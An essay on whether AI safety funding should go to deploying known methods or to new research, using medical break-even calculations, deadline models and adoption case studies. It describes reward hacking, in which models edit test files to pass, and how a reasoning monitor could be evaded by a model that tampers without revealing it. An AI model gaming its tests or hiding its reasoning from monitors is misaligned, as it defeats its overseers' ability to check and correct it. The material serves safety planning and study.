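# Implementing Known AI Safety Methods or Researching New Ones: How Their Value Compares

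## What counts as implementation work and what counts as new research

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether from people misusing a system or from the system's own behaviour. Implementation work means putting a known safety method into use, applying it correctly and keeping it working, through engineering, software tools, procedures and staff inside AI companies. New research means looking for a method, theory or finding that does not yet exist. The two compete for many of the same people and much of the same money.

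A funder who can pay one more salary might have to decide which of two grant applicants would do more good. One builds software that lets AI companies run known safety tests on every new model. The other works on an unsolved problem, such as how people can check the honesty of a system whose knowledge far exceeds their own. A job-seeker might face the same decision between an engineering post on a company's safety pipeline and a research post somewhere else.

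### The systems and what can go wrong with them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of data and then refines it, in large part through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or an ordinary program, such as one that runs the model's code and counts how many tests it passes. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can read this text for signs of misbehaviour.

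Alignment, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it, is the propensity of a model to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment is a propensity to use them in ways that conflict with those. (Whose intentions count depends on the context: the developer's, the user's or those of society at large.)

Graders can introduce misalignment because they only measure a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a model can pass the tests by editing the test file, reinforcement learning will strengthen its tendency to do so. This is called reward hacking. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, reports signs of it on coding tasks in partly trained versions of the company's Claude 3.7 model. Adjustments to Anthropic's standard training techniques removed some of it.

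### One method, from finding to effect

Suppose a researcher has an idea for catching this kind of tampering. A second, cheaper model reads the chain of thought during training and flags every attempt where it mentions interfering with the tests. An engineer then repairs the grader. The method and its figures below are invented, but the stages it has to pass through are realistic.

The researcher begins by giving a small model coding tasks with deliberately weak tests, so that she knows where the tampering is. Her monitor catches 80% of it. This is new research on any definition, since nobody knew beforehand whether the monitor would work. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) adapts NASA's scale for rating the maturity of its technology to machine learning, with levels from 0 (first principles) to 9 (deployment). For early experiments,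 it recommends quick and dirty code and even discourages thorough software testing.

Someone then has to repeat the result at scale, because an effect seen in a small model can vanish in a large one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner took this step for ten alignment failures, including reward hacking and deception, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI agents devised training methods on small models, using about half an hour of training on a single chip for each attempt. For each failure, the authors then applied a leading method to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the improvement held. Frontier models are much larger than that, so a developer would still have to repeat the test on its own model. Repetition at scale counts as research while the answer is in doubt, but much of the work is engineering, and only an organisation with a large model and the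 computing power to train it can do it. Suppose the tampering monitor now catches 60%.

Implementation and research overlap when a method has to be made efficient and reliable enough for production. In a full training run, the monitor would have to check an enormous number of attempts, and every false alarm would take up an engineer's time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage for activation probes at Google DeepMind. An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, and earlier studies had found probes promising for detecting misuse. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. When a probe averages over the whole text, a harmful passage in a long,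 otherwise harmless document has little effect on the result. Training directly on long documents increased the computing resources needed for training more than tenfold.

The team designed new probes that respond to the highest-scoring word or short stretch of text. It also combined a probe with a full language model, which classified only the roughly 8% of prompts for which the probe's result was uncertain. The combination had a lower error rate than the language model alone, though the error bars were wide, and the findings informed the probes that Google later deployed in Gemini. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence still succeed about as often as before. A funder who sorts proposals into "research" and "implementation" could not put this project in either category, because its purpose was to get a known method into a product and the team had to invent new classifier designs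 to do it.

Building the method into training or deployment is implementation work. For the tampering monitor, someone has to connect it to the software that runs reinforcement learning, settle who receives the flags and who may halt a training run, and keep the monitor from slowing the run down. The handoff from research to product is commonly called "the valley of death" because, Lavin and colleagues write, managers struggle at that point to find resources and fit the new technology into existing plans. Interacting technical constraints also make the work harder. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that a safety feature in Gemini has to satisfy hundreds of them, and that changing one thing has unpredictable effects on others. Shah sees this as a reason demand has shifted towards software engineers relative to machine-learning researchers.

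After that, the company has to check and maintain the monitor. A newer model may write terser reasoning, or new tasks may allow tricks that weren't in the original experiment, and the monitor will keep running and reporting few problems. So staff plant known cases of tampering, count how many the monitor misses, and retune it. The company's evaluation infrastructure is the software, secure computing and procedures that let staff test models repeatedly and compare the results. An embedded safety team is the group of employees who do this work at the company that trains and deploys the model. All of this is implementation until the monitor fails for reasons nobody understands, which calls for research again. Lavin and colleagues include such returns to earlier stages in their scale and call them "switchbacks". On their scale, any change to a deployed system sends it back at least to the integration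 stage.

Implementation and new research are therefore better distinguished by task than by job title. In a job advertisement, OpenAI describes its alignment team as both publishing research and integrating promising techniques into the models the company deploys.

Medicine has a more settled vocabulary for the same distinction. *Scoping implementation science for the beginner* (Lane-Fall, Curran and Beidas, 2019) tells researchers to ask whether a treatment works under tightly controlled conditions, then whether it works in ordinary practice, and only then how to get it into routine use. *Implementation science*, an introduction to the discipline, credits Curran with a plainer version, in which other research tests whether "The Thing" works and implementation research studies how to get people and organisations to do it. Lane-Fall and colleagues also allow for hybrid studies, which test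 a treatment in a new setting and study its uptake at the same time. These save time but need more resources and a team that knows how to run them. The work on Gemini's probes was somewhat like a hybrid study.

### The terms of the comparison

Efficacy is the share of a risk that a method removes where people apply it correctly. If the tampering monitor catches 60% of tampering and every catch leads to a repair, its efficacy is 60%. Coverage is the share of relevant models, training runs or uses to which a developer correctly applies the method. A company that runs the monitor on half of its training runs removes about 30% of the tampering, if tampering is equally common in both halves. The nearest medical term to coverage is fidelity, the degree to which practitioners carry out a treatment as its designers intended. Implementation mostly raises coverage, while new research mostly aims at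 higher efficacy. The break-even point is the efficacy a new method must reach to do as much good as applying the old one everywhere.

The value of a safety method also depends on whether it comes into use in time. The adoption lag is the time between someone showing that a method works and its routine use on frontier models. In medicine, Lane-Fall and colleagues cite an estimate that research findings may take 17 years to reach practice. The deadline is the moment after which a safety method comes too late, such as the arrival of AI systems able to cause a catastrophe. If the deadline is two years away, a method that needs three years to reach routine use removes none of the risk, however effective it is. If a method has not been discovered yet, the time needed to discover it adds to the delay.

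Counterfactual value is what a piece of work adds beyond what would have happened without it. If a company would otherwise have hired an equally good engineer four months later, the person who takes the job today adds four months of a working monitor. Those months may be worth a lot or very little, depending on what the company trains during them.

Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to a problem. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses it alongside scale (how much good solving the problem would do) and solvability (how much of the problem doubling the effort would solve). The essay *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* objects that one should count the people working on a particular solution. For example, plenty of money goes into preventing nuclear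 war, but very little into ways of feeding people after one. By that standard, a funder would want to know how many engineers work on tampering monitors as well as how many people work in AI safety. A reader fairly cautions in reply that a neglected solution in a crowded field is more likely to be neglected for a good reason.

### The case for implementation and two objections

The argument for putting the next person on implementation is that some existing methods are unused or only partly used. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) hold that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. *Putting up Bumpers* goes further and argues that half a dozen known ways of detecting misalignment, each built to the standard of a serious production effort, should be enough to catch potentially catastrophic misalignment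 in early systems of roughly human-expert ability. It expects no deep theory of alignment to arrive in time for those systems, and it concedes that the approach is likely to start failing with systems that reason far better than people do. One objection is that this work may not be neglected. AI companies want products that behave as intended, so they have their own reasons to pay for much of it, and outside funding may only replace money they would have spent. Another objection is that implementation can cause lock-in, where an early choice persists because switching has become hard, even when a better option exists. A company that has built its software, staff training and safety promises around the tampering monitor may keep using it long after a better method is found.

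### The next person or dollar

Neither the argument nor the objections settle which kind of work matters more in total. They don't need to, because both are necessary, since research lowers risk only when someone implements the methods it produces. The funder and the job-seeker want to know the marginal value of each kind of work, meaning the good that one more person or dollar would do, given everyone already at work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass childhood immunisation, which is extremely effective but less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously.

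The kind of work that does more good in total can be the one where an extra person adds less. People tend to take the best opportunities first, and 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. On that assumption, the total good from *n* people is *k* × ln(*n*), where *k* is how productive the kind of work is, and one more person adds about *k*/*n*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that implementation has a *k* of 300 and 600 people, while research has a *k* of 200 and 100 people. Implementation does about twice as much good in total (1,919 units against 921), but the next researcher adds 2 units and the next engineer only half a unit. If the head counts were swapped, the next engineer would add nine times as much as the next researcher. Which kind of work benefits more from an extra person therefore depends at least as much on how many people already do each as on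 the nature of the work, and the answer will change as people move.

The smooth curve leaves out increasing returns, which 80,000 Hours thinks may occur at very small scales, more commonly inside organisations than across whole problem areas. For example, if a safety pipeline needs four engineers to run, the first three may achieve little until the fourth arrives.

Research is also less likely to succeed in many cases, but the framework can still compare it with implementation by expected value. A 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it, so trying to develop a malaria vaccine can be compared with delivering bed nets. Job-seekers also have to consider how well their talents suit each kind of work, which funders can mostly ignore. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median,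 and a gap that large between someone's talent for engineering and their talent for research could outweigh the fourfold difference in the example above.

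## When better delivery beats a better method: the break-even calculation

The idea of a break-even point comes from medicine. Woolf and Johnson (2005), in *The Break-Even Point*, asked how much better a new drug would have to be to save as many lives as giving the old drug to everyone who needs it. They were writing about the United States, where, by one estimate, patients received 55% of recommended care. The main federal agency for research on delivering care had a budget of about $300 million, roughly a hundredth of the National Institutes of Health's. Woolf and Johnson suspected that people were dying because of this balance of spending.

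### Efficacy times coverage

The number of deaths a treatment prevents is the number that would otherwise occur, times the treatment's efficacy, times its coverage. Take a disease that kills 100,000 people a year and a drug that cuts the death rate by 20%. If 80% of eligible patients get the drug, it prevents 16,000 deaths. If all of them got it, it would prevent 20,000. A new drug that reaches the same 80% can match that only with an efficacy of at least 25%, because 100,000 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20,000. In general:

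break-even efficacy = old efficacy ÷ current coverage

At 60% coverage the old drug prevents only 12,000 deaths, and the break-even point rises to 33.3%.

Woolf and Johnson then applied the formula to two real classes of drug. Aspirin prevents about 23% of recurrent non-fatal strokes in people who have already had a stroke or a brief warning attack, but only 58% of eligible patients were getting aspirin or a similar drug. Out of 100,000 strokes, that coverage prevents 13,340, and full coverage would prevent 23,000. To match full coverage, a replacement that reached the same 58% of patients would need an efficacy of about 40%, more than 70% better than aspirin. In pharmaceutical industry trials with 22,976 participants, two candidates, clopidogrel and ticlopidine, were 10 to 12% better. At 58% coverage, a 12% improvement would prevent about 1,600 more strokes, while giving aspirin to every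 eligible patient would prevent 9,660 more.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, were a starker example. The older ones cut deaths from coronary artery disease over five years by up to 24%, and doctors prescribed them to 33% of eligible patients, so the break-even point was 72%. The newer rosuvastatin lowered harmful cholesterol 26% more than the older pravastatin. Its effect on deaths was not yet known, so Woolf and Johnson assumed a proportional improvement and estimated that it would save 2,000 extra lives per 100,000 deaths. They compared this with a trial in which staff stuck a red reminder on the front of patients' charts. Doctors started or intensified treatment for 94% of those patients, compared with 10% of a control group. If reminders raised nationwide coverage to 94%, the older statins would save 14,640 extra lives per 100,000 deaths, seven times as many as rosuvastatin.

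That last step is generous, since it assumes a whole country could reach the best coverage seen in a single trial. The conclusion holds without that assumption, because raising coverage from 33% to a little over 41% would have matched rosuvastatin.

The break-even point exceeds 100% whenever the old method's efficacy is higher than its coverage. In that case, no new method can match full delivery of the old one unless it also reaches more people. According to *Transforming Global Health by Improving the Science of Scale-Up*, universal use of oral rehydration therapy, which costs pennies, would cut deaths from childhood diarrhoea by over 90%, but only about four in ten children get it. The break-even point is therefore at least 225%. Even a perfect cure that reached the same four in ten would save fewer lives than the existing treatment given to every child. The tampering monitor has an efficacy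 of 60% and covers half of the company's training runs, so its break-even point is 120%.

Low efficacy reverses the result. If a drug prevents 5% of deaths and already reaches 80% of patients, perfect delivery would prevent one more death in a hundred, and a new drug would need an efficacy of only 6.25% to do as well. The older statins themselves came from laboratory research, and they replaced treatments that were less effective and harder to tolerate. Much of the disagreement about priorities in AI safety is over whether existing methods are more like aspirin or more like a drug that hardly works, which can't be determined from the formula.

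### What it costs to raise either one

The break-even point compares benefits and leaves out costs. Because the benefit is coverage multiplied by efficacy, a 10% proportional rise in either does the same amount of good. A funder still needs to know which rise would cost less from current levels.

Woolf and Johnson had some evidence that improving delivery was cheaper than developing better drugs. Only about one in 10,000 compounds that drug companies investigate becomes a drug, and only 22% of approved drugs were a significant improvement on those already for sale. Reviews of delivery programmes found that feedback to doctors could raise the probability of the right care by as much as 250%, and reminders by as much as 420%. The cost of developing one new drug, about $800 million, would have paid for $28 of reminders for every American who should be on a statin. But the failure rate matters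 only because it raises the cost of each success, and a modest improvement on an existing drug may be worth paying for if the extra cost of producing it is low.

Replying to Woolf and Johnson in the same issue of the journal, Teutsch and Berger (2005), in *Misaligned Incentives in America's Health*, saw no reason to assume that closing a gap in delivery is easier or cheaper than developing a new technology. Both worked for the drug company Merck, which sells statins. Drug companies were already paying for reminders, education and free medicines, with modest results, and many of the more intensive programmes were expensive or had effects that wore off. Half of new patients with chronic conditions stopped taking their regular medicine within a year. Their scepticism about the size of the effects seems justified, because a review of many programmes is better evidence than one trial with red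 stickers. But they gave no costs, and Woolf and Johnson had no cost for a national reminder system, so neither side showed which kind of improvement was cheaper.

Woolf and Johnson listed several weaknesses in their calculation, including that full coverage is rarely attainable. If a realistic programme could raise coverage from c₀ to c₁, the break-even efficacy is the old efficacy times c₁/c₀. Raising aspirin use from 58% to 75% of patients gives a break-even point of about 30%, compared with 40% for full coverage. The newer drugs, with an efficacy of roughly 26%, would still have fallen short.

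They also assumed that untreated patients face the same risk as treated ones, but doctors may well treat the people in most danger first. If the untreated 42% of stroke patients had half the risk of the others, the treated 58% would account for 73% of the strokes, and the break-even point for a new drug would fall to about 31%. The same correction applies to AI. A company that can monitor only half of its training runs will presumably pick the half it considers riskiest, so a count of covered runs would understate the protection it already has.

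The calculation also counts everyone who receives a treatment as receiving it properly, and it ignores side effects. Woolf and Johnson called the choice between efficacy and delivery a false dichotomy, because a drug that patients find easier to take also reaches more of them. Low coverage can also be a reason to research new treatments. *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa* reports that experts ranking research gave priority to entirely new interventions for deadly conditions where nothing existing could reach most children. Similarly, when an AI safety method slows a product down too much to deploy, an engineer can push for its adoption, or a researcher can look for one that slows the product less.

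The limitation they considered most important was that their argument needs a decision maker who controls the money for both drug development and clinics, and no one in American health care does. An AI company does control both kinds of spending for its own models, so its managers could make this trade. An outside funder is closer to the American situation, because a company may respond to a grant by moving its own staff elsewhere.

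Health economists later built the trade-off into formal models. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* (Heggie, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 studies of this kind. Sixteen of them use a framework by Fenwick and colleagues that compares the value of wider use with the value of further research, using four situations that combine current or perfect knowledge with current or perfect use. One lesson from this literature is that analysts overstate the value of research when they assume that everyone will act on the results fully and at once. If a new safety method will reach only half of the relevant models, a funder has to halve its value too. Costs can also change with uptake, since a new procedure may need equipment up front and get cheaper as people learn it.

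### Adding the deadline

So far the calculation compares two finished states and ignores how long it takes to reach either. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) compares Sweden's actual use of ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots after a heart attack, from 2011 to 2015 with full use from the start, and estimates the loss at 2,941 years of healthy life. Of that loss, 44% came from the first year, when doctors had barely begun to prescribe the drug, and 22% came from slow spread. The other 34% came from use levelling off too low, at an average of 79% of eligible patients.

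For AI safety the delay may matter more, because of the deadline. The following model is only an illustration. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any year, at a constant rate *h*. The chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is exp(−*ht*). A known method with efficacy *e₀* and an adoption lag of *L* years is then worth

*e₀* × exp(−*hL*).

A new method with efficacy *e₁* first takes *R* years of research, which succeeds with probability *p*, and then goes through the same adoption lag. It is worth

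*p* × *e₁* × exp(−*h*(*R* + *L*)).

Dividing the new method's value by the known method's gives

*p* × (*e₁*/*e₀*) × exp(−*hR*).

The lag *L* cancels out because a longer lag reduces the value of both methods by the same proportion, so it gives no reason to prefer the known one. The research time and the risk of failure do count against the new method. To break even, it needs an efficacy of *e₀* × exp(*hR*)/*p*. If *h* = 0.25 (which puts the deadline four years away on average), research takes two years, and the chance of success is even, the new method has to be 3.3 times as effective as the known one.

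The comparison works out differently under a fixed deadline. The table assumes an efficacy of 20% for the known method and 60% for the new one, along with the two years of research and even odds. Each entry is the expected share of the risk that the method removes.

| | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known method, constant yearly chance | 15.6% | 12.1% | 7.4% |
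| New method, constant yearly chance | 14.2% | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Known method, deadline at 3.5 years | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| New method, deadline at 3.5 years | 30% | 0% | 0% |

If the chance of the deadline arriving is the same every year, the new method is worth 91% as much as the known one, whatever the lag. If the deadline instead falls at exactly 3.5 years, the new method is the better bet with a one-year lag, because it arrives at year three. With a two-year lag, it arrives at year four, half a year too late to help, so the known method is better.

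Most people who worry about a deadline expect the danger to grow as models become more capable, which pushes the answer in the same direction as a fixed deadline. If *h* starts at zero and rises by 0.1 a year, two years of research reduce a new method's value by 33% when the lag is one year and by 63% when it is four. Long lags therefore favour known methods, but only if the risk is concentrated later on. The result also depends on the two lags being equal. A known method that is already halfway through adoption has less of its lag left, while a new one that fits easily into existing software may have a shorter lag. At *h* = 0.25, each extra year of lag for one method reduces its value by 22%.

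Shortening the lag is valuable in every version of the calculation. Halving *L* multiplies a method's value by exp(*hL*/2). At *h* = 0.25, this adds 13% when the lag is one year and 65% when it is four. The gain applies to every method not yet deployed, including those nobody has discovered, so an engineer who builds a faster route from experiment to deployment also makes research more valuable. With the fixed deadline in the table, cutting the lag from two years to one makes the new method, otherwise worthless, the better choice.

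Medicine has a rough counterpart to this figure. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, cite an estimate that British research on heart disease earned a yearly return of 9% in better health, given a 17-year lag between research and benefit. The return would have been 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag. They add that some lag is needed to check that a treatment is safe and works. In AI, repeating a result on a large model is a similar check that takes time, and a company that skipped it to save a few months might deploy something useless.

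Global health also offers a test of how people choose when the deadline is fixed. The United Nations had set a 2015 target for reducing child mortality, and the World Health Organization asked experts to rank research on the five main causes of death. All five rankings largely favoured research on health policy and systems, according to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, a retrospective by the consultant who coordinated them. For deaths from lack of oxygen at birth, three-quarters of the top ten priorities concerned delivery. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia* attributes this to the many deaths with known solutions and to the short time left. The experts on premature birth knew they were giving something up, as *Setting research priorities to reduce global mortality from preterm birth* contrasts the need for rapid progress with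 "long-term strategic solutions of the greatest potential". These rankings are expert opinions about which research to do on delivery, not about delivery itself, but they do show that specialists lean the way the fixed-deadline model predicts. One difference is that a solution that arrived after 2015 would still have saved children's lives, while an AI safety method that arrives late may not help.

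### Published models of safety work against a deadline

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, came to nearly the opposite view in *The timing of labour* (2014). His subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. His main argument for waiting is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of one kind of AI may find that it was the wrong kind, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

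Other work gains from an early start. Ord's examples are setting the right course, improving skills and organisations, and attracting people and money, which he thought could be ten times as valuable early on. He also mentions that some research has serial depth, meaning that its steps have to follow one another, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. This is the best reason in his essay for beginning new research early, although he was less certain of it than of the rest.

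These conclusions depend on how far away the deadline is. Ord used a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he had 25 to 35 years in mind. A planner who expects the deadline within a few years would gain little from a movement that takes a decade to grow. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when the dangerous systems will probably resemble existing ones. It doesn't obviously favour either implementation or new research, though, since an engineer can waste years on a pipeline for an obsolete kind of model, and a theorist can waste years on a kind that nobody builds.

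In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) explicitly accounted for uncertainty about when AI will arrive. Like 80,000 Hours, he assumed logarithmic returns, but for the chance of solving a safety problem. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem beforehand, so each person's work counts for more. The value of work aimed at early AI, relative to work aimed at late AI, is then the product of three ratios: how likely early AI is compared with late AI, how much better today's work fits the early case, and how much more work the late case would eventually receive. The median estimates from colleagues at the institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made preparing for early AI about 3.3 times as valuable, even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely.

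The few estimates varied widely. For the last ratio alone, they ranged from 1.4 to 30, which changes the answer from about 0.5 to about 10. Cotton-Barratt also tried assuming that work done now attracts more work later, and the late case then came out about 1.5 times as valuable. He used "soon" to mean within twenty years. If returns are logarithmic, the argument should be even stronger for a deadline of two or three years, and it favours whatever can be finished in that time. That will often be adopting a known method, but it could be a quick research project.

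Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt separates finding a method from getting developers to use it. Cook and Corlouer (2022) come closer in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which models a single funder who spends on research and influence. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) "Research" covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. "Influence" is the degree of control over how developers build AGI, through personal connections or policy. Influence is broader than coverage but plays a similar role, since knowledge protects nobody if developers ignore it. Research can lose relevance as technology changes, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

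In most of Cook and Corlouer's scenarios, the best plan is to spend roughly equal amounts on research and influence. This result depends heavily on how well one can substitute for the other. If the two are poor substitutes, the funder should buy influence quickly, because Cook and Corlouer assume that the field already has much more research than influence. If the two are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, which they assume is cheaper. Woolf and Johnson's product of efficacy and coverage lies between these extremes, because higher efficacy can make up for some missing coverage but does nothing at zero coverage. The even split rests on Cook and Corlouer's own guesses about costs and returns, as they stress, so it is weak evidence about where the next dollar should go.

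Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the deadline as a limit on how long a regulator can delay AI development before a rival catches up. Each addition to the stock of safety knowledge lowers the risk of every later model. Gan's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and illustrate the group's judgements rather than measurements. In that scenario, the monthly risk from the most capable model, before any safety knowledge, is about 57 times the permitted ceiling, so the risk has to be halved 5.8 times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. The regulator can therefore keep risk under the ceiling and meet the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

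In this model, knowledge protects as soon as researchers have it, with no adoption lag. If results instead take *L* months to reach the models, only those from the first 30 − *L* months arrive in time, and the required productivity becomes 17.2/(30 − *L*). A lag of six months raises it from 57% to 72%, and a lag of twelve months raises it to 96%. Beyond about 13 months, no amount of safety research at the assumed productivity would be enough. These figures extend Gan's bound and depend on all its guesses, but they show that a delay much shorter than medicine's 17 years could use up most of the margin.

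Gan disagrees with Ord about timing. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, he finds that when the extra computing power for safety comes out of what customers would have used, a company should use more of it early, because knowledge that arrives early protects more of what follows. The disagreement depends mainly on whether early knowledge still works on later models, and Gan's standard case assumes that it fully does. When he assumes that half of it is lost over the period and that stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a year-long pause for safety research moves from the beginning of the period to the tenth month. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

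### Where the medical analogy breaks

In medicine, the harms add up across patients. A patient who misses out on aspirin may have a stroke, but that doesn't undo the benefit to anyone else. With AI, a single model left without safety measures might cause the whole catastrophe. This is sometimes a decisive argument for coverage, depending on how dangerous each model is.

Suppose ten companies each have a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. A known method halves the risk, and eight of the companies use it. By the medical formula, a new method used by the same eight would have to cut the risk by 62.5% to match giving the old method to all ten. Calculating the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe gives nearly the same break-even point, 62.9%. Now suppose each unprotected model has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. The two uncovered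 companies alone create a 99% risk, so no improvement to the method the other eight use can bring the total below that. Giving the old method to all ten doesn't help either, because ten models with a 45% risk each are almost certain to produce at least one catastrophe. Only a method that is both nearly perfect and nearly universal makes much difference. With 99% efficacy and full coverage, the total risk falls to about 9%.

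The benefits may also come all at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a developer has a "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely. AI is safe only if that range lies above the capability the developer has actually reached, so halving the distance to safety achieves nothing by itself. If applying known methods properly would keep the range above that level, implementation is enough and further research can wait, but if the range would still fall short, even full coverage adds no safety. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, so the practical version of the model is a curve like the one Cook and Corlouer use, where extra work achieves little at either end and a great deal in the middle. A funder then has to judge which end the field is closer to, and the measured percentage of risk removed on today's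 models is only indirect evidence about that.

Finally, a drug that worked on last year's patients will nearly always work on this year's, although antibiotics are an exception because bacteria evolve resistance. A safety method has to work on models that don't exist yet, and it may stop working suddenly. The tampering monitor, for instance, becomes useless if the next model can tamper without writing anything revealing. Gan's version, in which knowledge gradually loses value as capability rises, may therefore be too optimistic.

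The possibility of sudden failure can change the break-even point a lot. The tampering monitor's break-even point was 120%, which no new method could reach. If there is an even chance that the monitor stops working before the dangerous models arrive, the expected benefit of running it everywhere is halved, and the break-even point falls to 60%. A new method could reach that, but the calculation assumes it would keep working when those models arrive. If it were just as likely to fail as the monitor, its expected benefit would also be halved, and the break-even point would return to 120%.

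## How long AI companies take to adopt a safety method, and why

AI companies have put some safety methods into use within months of the first published result and others only after years, so medicine's 17-year delay is a poor guide to their speed. The table below covers five methods, including activation probes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards the kind of output people prefer when they compare its answers. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, replaces much of that feedback with the judgements of an AI model that follows a written list of principles. Constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), are separate models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons. Inoculation prompting means instructing a model to misbehave during training so that it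 behaves better later without that instruction. Of these four methods, RLHF and Constitutional AI have the longest record.

| Method | First demonstration | First production use | Gap | Invented by the company that adopted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | January 2022, as the default in OpenAI's paid service for developers | 4 years 7 months | Yes, with DeepMind |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023, Anthropic's Claude | 3 months | Yes |
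| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 4 months | Yes |
| Activation probes | 2016 as a research tool, 2023 as a safety monitor | By January 2026, Google's Gemini | 9 to 10 years, or 2 to 3 | No |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | By November 2025, in training Claude | A month or so | Partly |

RLHF took so long to adopt mainly because no product could use it yet. The 2017 experiments trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, and OpenAI did not sell access to a language model until 2020. Kramár and colleagues trace probes to a 2016 technique for finding out what information a neural network holds at each layer. Researchers only later adapted that technique into a safety monitor.

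The three methods with the shortest gaps were all developed at least partly by the company that adopted them. In the case of the classifiers, Anthropic had also already committed in its safety policy to stronger protections for any model that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of inventing a method in-house from the effects of low cost or a prior commitment.

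Being easy to implement clearly helped the adoption of inoculation prompting, which changes little more than the instructions in the training data. In one small test, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment", trained a model to give answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But a separate 2025 paper with the same main title found that the unwanted behaviour can come back. Its models were trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. They behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out the bad behaviour, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. A company that adopts a method within weeks has had little time to find out how much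 a weakness like this matters.

The table makes companies look faster to adopt safety methods than they are, because it leaves out every method they never adopted. It also counts a method as adopted at first use, when coverage may still be far from complete. Before August 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored its models' reasoning in the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and many other runs in which models used tools had no such monitor.

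### What production conditions did to the probes

The Gemini project is the best-documented case of applying a safety method under production conditions. The task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second language model could do this, but an equally capable one might double the cost of every conversation. A probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

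Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, and tested them under conditions that a real product would face. Some test prompts contained whole code repositories and ran to over 900,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The table shows results for six classifiers. The last column is a weighted average over nine kinds of test, several of which are not in the table.

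| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Probe that learns which words to weight most (attention probe) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Probe that takes the peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe with long prompts in its training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
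| New design that the team selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The first two probes do reasonably well on short prompts but are useless on long ones. Using the highest score instead of the average fixes that. However, a million-token prompt offers many chances for a harmless passage to score highly by accident, so false alarms increase. The selected design takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average. A single odd token is then not enough to trigger the probe, and a real attack still stands out among 900,000 harmless tokens because their scores are not averaged with it.

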